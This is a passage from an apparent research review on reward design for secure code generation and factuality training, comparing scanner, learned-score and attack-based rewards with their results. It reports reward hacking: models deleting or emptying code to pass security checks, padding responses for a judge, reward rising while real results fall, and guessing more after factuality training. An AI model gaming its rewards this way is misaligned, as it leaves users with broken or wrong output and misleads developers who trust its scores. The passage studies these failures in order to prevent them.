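| Judge, limits on reasoning and code length, harder examples, longer training | 96.3% | 739 |

Requiring similarity to a reference stopped the deletions but also penalised valid repairs that looked different. The judge accepted more kinds of repair but scored thorough responses higher, so responses became much longer until the researchers limited their length. The model's scores on ordinary programming tasks were already unchanged before the final extension of training, which is good evidence that it no longer removed useful code. The security figures are weaker evidence because CodeGuru supplied both the reward and the final score.

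Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the scanner with a model trained to detect vulnerabilities. To protect function without writing tests for thousands of tasks, they compared each new program with the one the original model would have written. Their reward is

format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

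where security is 2 for code judged safe and 0 otherwise, length is between −2 and 1, and similarity compares the structure of the two programs on a scale from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted, safe program of suitable length and with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. An unsafe program of suitable length earns 2. Empty code in the correct format earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, even though the detector judges it safe.

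The method avoided the losses that Wu and colleagues measured for two earlier techniques, but its gains were modest when real tests checked function. On CWEval, a combined score for security and function rose from 32.9% to 34.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 30.4% to 34.3% for a 3-billion-parameter one, but fell from 19.0% to 18.1% for CodeLlama-7B. Similarity to the original program is only a rough measure of whether code works, and the original may not have worked either.

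### Rewards from real attacks

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, compared several security rewards. Half of the total reward was the share of unit tests passed, to keep the code working, and the other half came from a static analyser, a learned security score, or FALCON, their own system. In FALCON, a model writes scripts that attack the program, and fixed rules check for signs of a successful attack when the scripts run. If the result is inconclusive, the program counts as secure, so that false alarms don't teach the model being trained to write overcautious code.

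The table shows the share of programs that were both working and secure in tests the training didn't use, for two Qwen2.5-Coder models:

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned score | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and learned score | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned score | 52.0% | 77.3% |

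Every model's training reward rose steadily. But with the static analyser or the learned score alone, the 3B model's results on the separate tests eventually fell while its reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

The static analyser still helped when combined with FALCON, perhaps because it can flag flaws that the attack scripts don't reach. Adding the learned score to the analyser did not help, so combining two unreliable signals doesn't always work.

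The same kinds of signal ranked similarly when used as feedback. In a five-round repair loop with GPT-5.4 mini, FALCON raised the share of working and secure programs by 25.2 percentage points, and CodeQL raised it by 6.7. When a model judged the source code instead, its own security score rose by 16 points, but the actual share of working and secure programs didn't change.

### Empty programs and empty answers

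An empty program and an answer without claims both pass vacuously, but training should treat them differently. Under Le and colleagues' reward, an empty program gets at most half the points if it fails every unit test. A working program with a vulnerability also gets half, and only a program that works and resists the attacks gets all of them. Users almost never want an empty program, so tests can penalise it without much risk of punishing good behaviour.

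"I don't know" is harder to score because it is sometimes the best answer. Always penalising it encourages the model to guess, while always giving it full marks encourages the model not to answer. The right reward depends on whether the model could have answered, which a developer can only estimate. In a long answer, the same problem applies to each claim the model leaves out.

Training meant to improve factuality can make a model guess more. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained Llama model declined to answer 81% of the questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. After training with FactGRPO it declined 41%, and after training with FAITH it declined none. Both methods raised the share of correct answers only from 3.4% to about 5%, so nearly all of the extra answers were wrong.
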